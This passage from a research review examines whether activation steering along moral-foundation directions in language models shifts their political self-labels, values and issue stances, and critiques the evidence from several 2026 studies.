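A breakdown by statement would help to separate the explanations, since the paper gives shifts by axis and the overall share of answers that reversed, which can't show whether only the relevant positions changed. The fixed-label test, in which only the value varies, would also help, but none of the studies discussed here has run it. There seems to be no independent replication of the original experiment yet.

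Yuan and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their original abstract, where they said they would investigate "the causal relationship between moral values and political positioning". They write that models have no ideology in the human sense and simulate ideological answers from statistical patterns in their training data. They also acknowledge that the political test has no neutral option, that they tested no culturally diverse personas, and that strategists' answers may partly reflect what sounds socially desirable. The version of *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* presented at a conference in October 2026 drops the phrase about a causal relationship from its abstract, which instead describes manipulating the moral conditioning and investigating changes in the models' political behaviour. The researchers point out that such changes can't reveal the mechanism that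 produced them, and suggest that future work look at the models' internal representations.

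## Changing a model's internal moral representations and reading its politics

When a prompt lists moral answers, the model can infer a political type from them. Steering partly avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Only one study discussed here steered models along a moral direction and then asked about their politics. Steering from authority towards care made the political self-label more liberal in just 4 of the 14 models.

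### Finding a moral direction and adding it

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models: the base and instruction-trained versions of two sizes of Llama 3.1, three sizes of Qwen2.5, one Qwen3 model and one Mistral model.

They began with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation. In one scenario for the care foundation, a teenager laughs loudly as someone fumbles with groceries. GPT-5 mini wrote most of the scenarios in the style of an established set, and human experts reviewed them. Another 200 or so scenarios described breaches of social convention.

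A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each scenario and calculated, for every layer:

direction = mean activation on the foundation's scenarios − mean activation on the contrast scenarios

In the main experiment, the contrast scenarios were the breaches of convention. Anything the two sets have in common, such as their sentence structure, cancels out. The researchers scaled the direction to a length of 1 and added it at one layer while the model read a questionnaire item:

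new activation = old activation + ρ × typical activation size × direction

The steering strength, ρ, took seven values from −0.20 to 0.20. At 0.20, the push is a fifth as large as a typical activation. Within this range, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. Pushes stronger than this began to damage some models.

Instead of recording the model's chosen answer to each MFQ-2 item, Yu and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings:

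item score = sum over the five ratings of (rating × its probability)

If a model gives a 30% probability to 3, 50% to 4 and 20% to 5, the score is 3.9. This method uses no random sampling and detects changes too small to alter the most likely answer. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the scores at the seven strengths. Because ρ spans 0.4, a slope of 1 means the score rises by 0.4 points over the whole range.

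### What 68 out of 70 shows

Steering worked in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. In each of these, the foundation's score rose as ρ increased, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-trained Qwen3 model.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the largest response among those that passed. Small pushes in any direction usually change a smoothly varying score almost linearly. A random direction would probably raise the score at some layers and lower it at others, so it might also pass at one of the dozens of layers. Yu and colleagues report no steering along random directions. The result therefore shows that small internal changes can move MFQ-2 scores, but it is weaker evidence that the directions are specifically moral.

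The size of the effect also varied a lot. The slope was 0.13 for base Mistral and 2.62 after instruction training, or about 0.05 and 1.05 points over the whole range. But instruction training made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and the directions separated the posts only modestly. Base models separated authority best, but even at its best layer, the typical base model's direction ranked a post about authority above a baseline post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

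### Steering one foundation can move the others

For each direction, the main experiment's results include only the matching score, such as the care score for the care direction, so they don't show whether the other foundations' scores changed too. Andersen and Dichas reported all five scores when they steered models answering the Norwegian MFQ, and the scores they weren't targeting also changed a lot.

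Their cruder method was to take the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting sentences, such as one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and add five times that difference at layer 15. The table shows the results for Gemma 4. Foundation scores run from 6 to 36, and the last row gives the moral gap in points per item.

| | No steering | Towards loyalty | Towards betrayal | Towards care and fairness | Towards the binding foundations |
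|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 17.1 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 22.1 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 30.5 | 21.5 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| Moral gap | 1.84 | −0.56 | 0.69 | −0.03 | −0.38 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the authority score more than the loyalty score. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered the loyalty score but raised it slightly. Steering towards care and fairness lowered the scores for both and raised those for the binding foundations, which eliminated the moral gap. The two Qwen3 models did even worse, giving almost the same score to all five foundations when steered towards loyalty or betrayal.

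Prompts worked much better in the same study. Andersen and Dichas's prompts described a person who valued either care and fairness or the binding foundations. Between the two descriptions, the two groups of scores moved a combined 20 to 33 points in the expected directions in the three models that passed the attention check.

Other ways of steering may still work, even though theirs failed. They used one sentence pair, one layer and one strength, all chosen on a different model, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of scenarios and searched for the best layer. But their failure shows why a rise in the intended score isn't enough. If steering towards care also changes fairness and authority in unexpected ways, its effect on politics is hard to predict.

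### From authority towards care, and then to politics

To test the effect on political views, Yu and colleagues calculated a new direction by subtracting the mean activation on authority scenarios from the mean on care scenarios. Adding this direction to a model's activations pushes it from authority towards care. For each model, they chose the layer based on how much steering there changed the gap between its MFQ-2 care and authority scores (care minus authority). They then asked the model, "How would you describe your political views?" The answers ranged from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and they averaged these weighted by probability, as before.

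If the models follow the human pattern, the push should lower this number. It should also shift four of Schwartz's basic values, raising universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and lowering tradition and conformity. The researchers added two broader Schwartz measures that combine these values with each other or with related ones.

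The table shows how much the political self-label changes from the strongest push towards authority to the strongest push towards care, calculated from the reported slopes. A negative number means the label became more liberal, as predicted. The table also shows how many of the six Schwartz measures moved as predicted.

| Model | Base: self-label | Base: Schwartz | Instruction-trained: self-label | Instruction-trained: Schwartz |
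|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.06 | 6 | +0.02 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.08 | 6 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.27 | 6 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.24 | 6 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.27 | 6 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.06 | 1 | +0.05 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.03 | 0 | −0.10 | 6 |

Four models became more liberal, four showed no measurable change, and six moved slightly in the wrong direction, becoming more conservative. The average shift was still towards liberal, but by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of that came from the three base Qwen2.5 models, which share a developer, and even they shifted by only about a quarter of a point.

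The main text nevertheless says that steering shifts political ideology as theory predicts, "recovering the established binding–conservatism correspondence in moral psychology". The appendix figures don't support this. The test also used only authority, one of the three binding foundations, so even a perfect result would not have applied to loyalty or purity.

The Schwartz results are better, with 64 of 84 shifts (76%) in the predicted direction. Leaving out the two combined measures barely changes the share (43 of 56, or 77%). But the successes cluster by model. All six measures shifted as predicted in eight models, and two or fewer did in three, so the 84 results are closer to 14 independent ones. Some of the shifts counted as successes are also tiny, such as a rise in benevolence of 0.0004 points over the whole range in the base Qwen2.5 14B model.

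Schwartz's values are also closer in meaning to the moral foundations than political positions are. Conformity is similar to respect for authority, and benevolence is similar to care. A model can connect these values to the foundations without connecting morality to politics.

Models whose values moved further did not generally show larger political shifts, though they should have if the changed values produced those shifts. In the instruction-trained Llama 8B model, conformity fell by 0.48 points over the steering range, but the self-label moved by only 0.02, in the wrong direction. In the base Qwen2.5 14B model, conformity fell by 0.03 points, yet the self-label became 0.24 points more liberal. This counts against changed values as the cause, at least for the values and self-label that the study measured.

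### A noisy question or suppressed politics?

One of the two explanations Yu and colleagues give for the weak political result is that a single question is a noisy measure. The same prompt and push always produce the same score, so there is no random noise, but the score could depend on quirks of the wording or numbering. GPT-3.5's political label, for example, changed when researchers reversed the options. Asking several questions, each with the scale in both orders, would reduce this problem. A noisy measure is a reasonable explanation for mixed results, but it is not evidence that the expected link exists.

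The other explanation is that human feedback training suppresses political self-description in instruction-trained models. At first sight, this fits the Qwen2.5 results well, because all three base models moved as predicted and none of the instruction-trained versions moved at all. If training makes a model almost certain of one answer, such as the middle option, a small change to its internal representations can't shift its average answer.

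But instruction training also made these models' values less responsive to steering. In the 7B version, the slopes for universalism and benevolence fell from more than 0.9 to 0.04 or less. So the loss of the political effect may be part of a general resistance to this kind of steering.

The other models don't fit the suppression explanation. Four of the seven base models moved in the wrong direction, although they had no instruction training to suppress anything. Mistral moved in the wrong direction before instruction training and in the right one afterwards, which is the reverse of the expected pattern.

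*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) offers independent evidence on suppression from Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave the base and instruction-trained versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, while the instruction-trained one listed arguments on both sides. Tam then steered both versions using internal features that respond to partisan rhetoric. Steering with a feature associated with attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-trained model still described them neutrally.

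So training seems to hold back political expression in this model. But it can't explain the moral steering result, because the base version also moved in the wrong direction, so there was no liberal shift for training to suppress. Tam also notes that Meta used no reinforcement learning in Llama 3.1's post-training, so the label "RLHF suppression" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) isn't quite right for the Llama models, although Meta did train them on preferences between answers.

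The weak result is about how a model labels its own politics, which could change separately from its positions on issues. A model could keep calling itself moderate while its answers on abortion or taxes changed, or it could change only its label. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* found large shifts in responses to political statements after moral prompts, but nobody seems to have repeated that test by steering the model's internal moral representations instead.

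### Is care versus authority a political direction inside a model?

The models' internal structure gives little support to the political test's assumption that moving a model from authority towards care also moves it from the binding foundations towards the individualizing ones. Yu and colleagues measured how well each pair of foundations could be told apart, and found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable, and purity was separate from the rest in 12 models.

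Steering a model away from authority might therefore also steer it away from fairness. In people, lower fairness scores go with conservatism, so this would work against the expected liberal shift. The paper doesn't report fairness scores under this steering, so this is only a possibility.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for the split between individualizing and binding foundations in three small base models and found no evidence of it. The study added liberty as a sixth foundation. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

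The study also found that the moral directions shared a common component, with an average cosine of 0.26 between pairs (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The average for comparable non-moral concepts was 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the structure reflects statistics of the training text. That would fit the learned-association explanation, but finding the structure in base models doesn't by itself show which features of the text produced it.

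Another uncertainty is whether a direction that seems moral is specific to morality or is a general one for judging things good or bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, located the components that changed 14 models' answers to moral questions, and found that the same components contributed about equally to judgments of etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence.

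Subtracting authority scenarios from care scenarios should remove most of this general judgment, since both sets describe wrongdoing, but it may leave differences in setting. The instructions for emotional harm scenarios specified strangers and ruled out hierarchical roles, while authority scenarios naturally involve people such as bosses and teachers. The direction could partly represent whether people are strangers or are related by rank, a difference with no obvious political meaning.

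### Political directions work better

Steering can change a model's political output when the direction is itself political. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The direction ranks a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. Steering the model left produced the claim that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective", while steering it right produced a description of the policy as "a nightmare for taxpayers". Steering also reversed the model's position on a $15 minimum wage.

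These examples were selected from 150 prompts, and no score was given for how often positions changed. Some pushes didn't work as intended. For example, the model opposed repealing Obamacare when pushed in either direction. But other researchers obtained similar effects. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) shows that steering Llama along Democrat and Republican directions changes its answers on gun control, abortion and immigration, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports political shifts from steering in several languages.

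The contrast is clearest in the instruction-trained Llama 8B model. Pushing its activations in a political direction by 15% to 30% of their size could reverse its stance on an issue. Pushing them from authority toward care by up to 20% moved its political label 0.02 points the wrong way. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different layers and measured different outcomes, but it suggests that the model's politics can change and that pushing from authority toward care is a poor way to change them.

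The angle between the moral and political directions would help explain this. If both have a length of 1, then at the layer where researchers add the moral direction:

movement along the political direction = size of the moral push × cosine of the angle between them

With a cosine of 0.1, for instance, a 20% push along the moral direction moves the activation only 2% along the political direction. None of these studies reports the angle between the two directions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It examines how liberal and conservative viewpoints change a model's representations of common words, but it doesn't steer moral values.

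A small angle between the moral and political directions would support the learned-association explanation, since the model would be using largely the same internal direction for both. The value-driven explanation would be better supported if the two directions were nearly unrelated and steering the model along the moral one still changed its stances on issues, because later layers would then have to turn the moral change into a political one.
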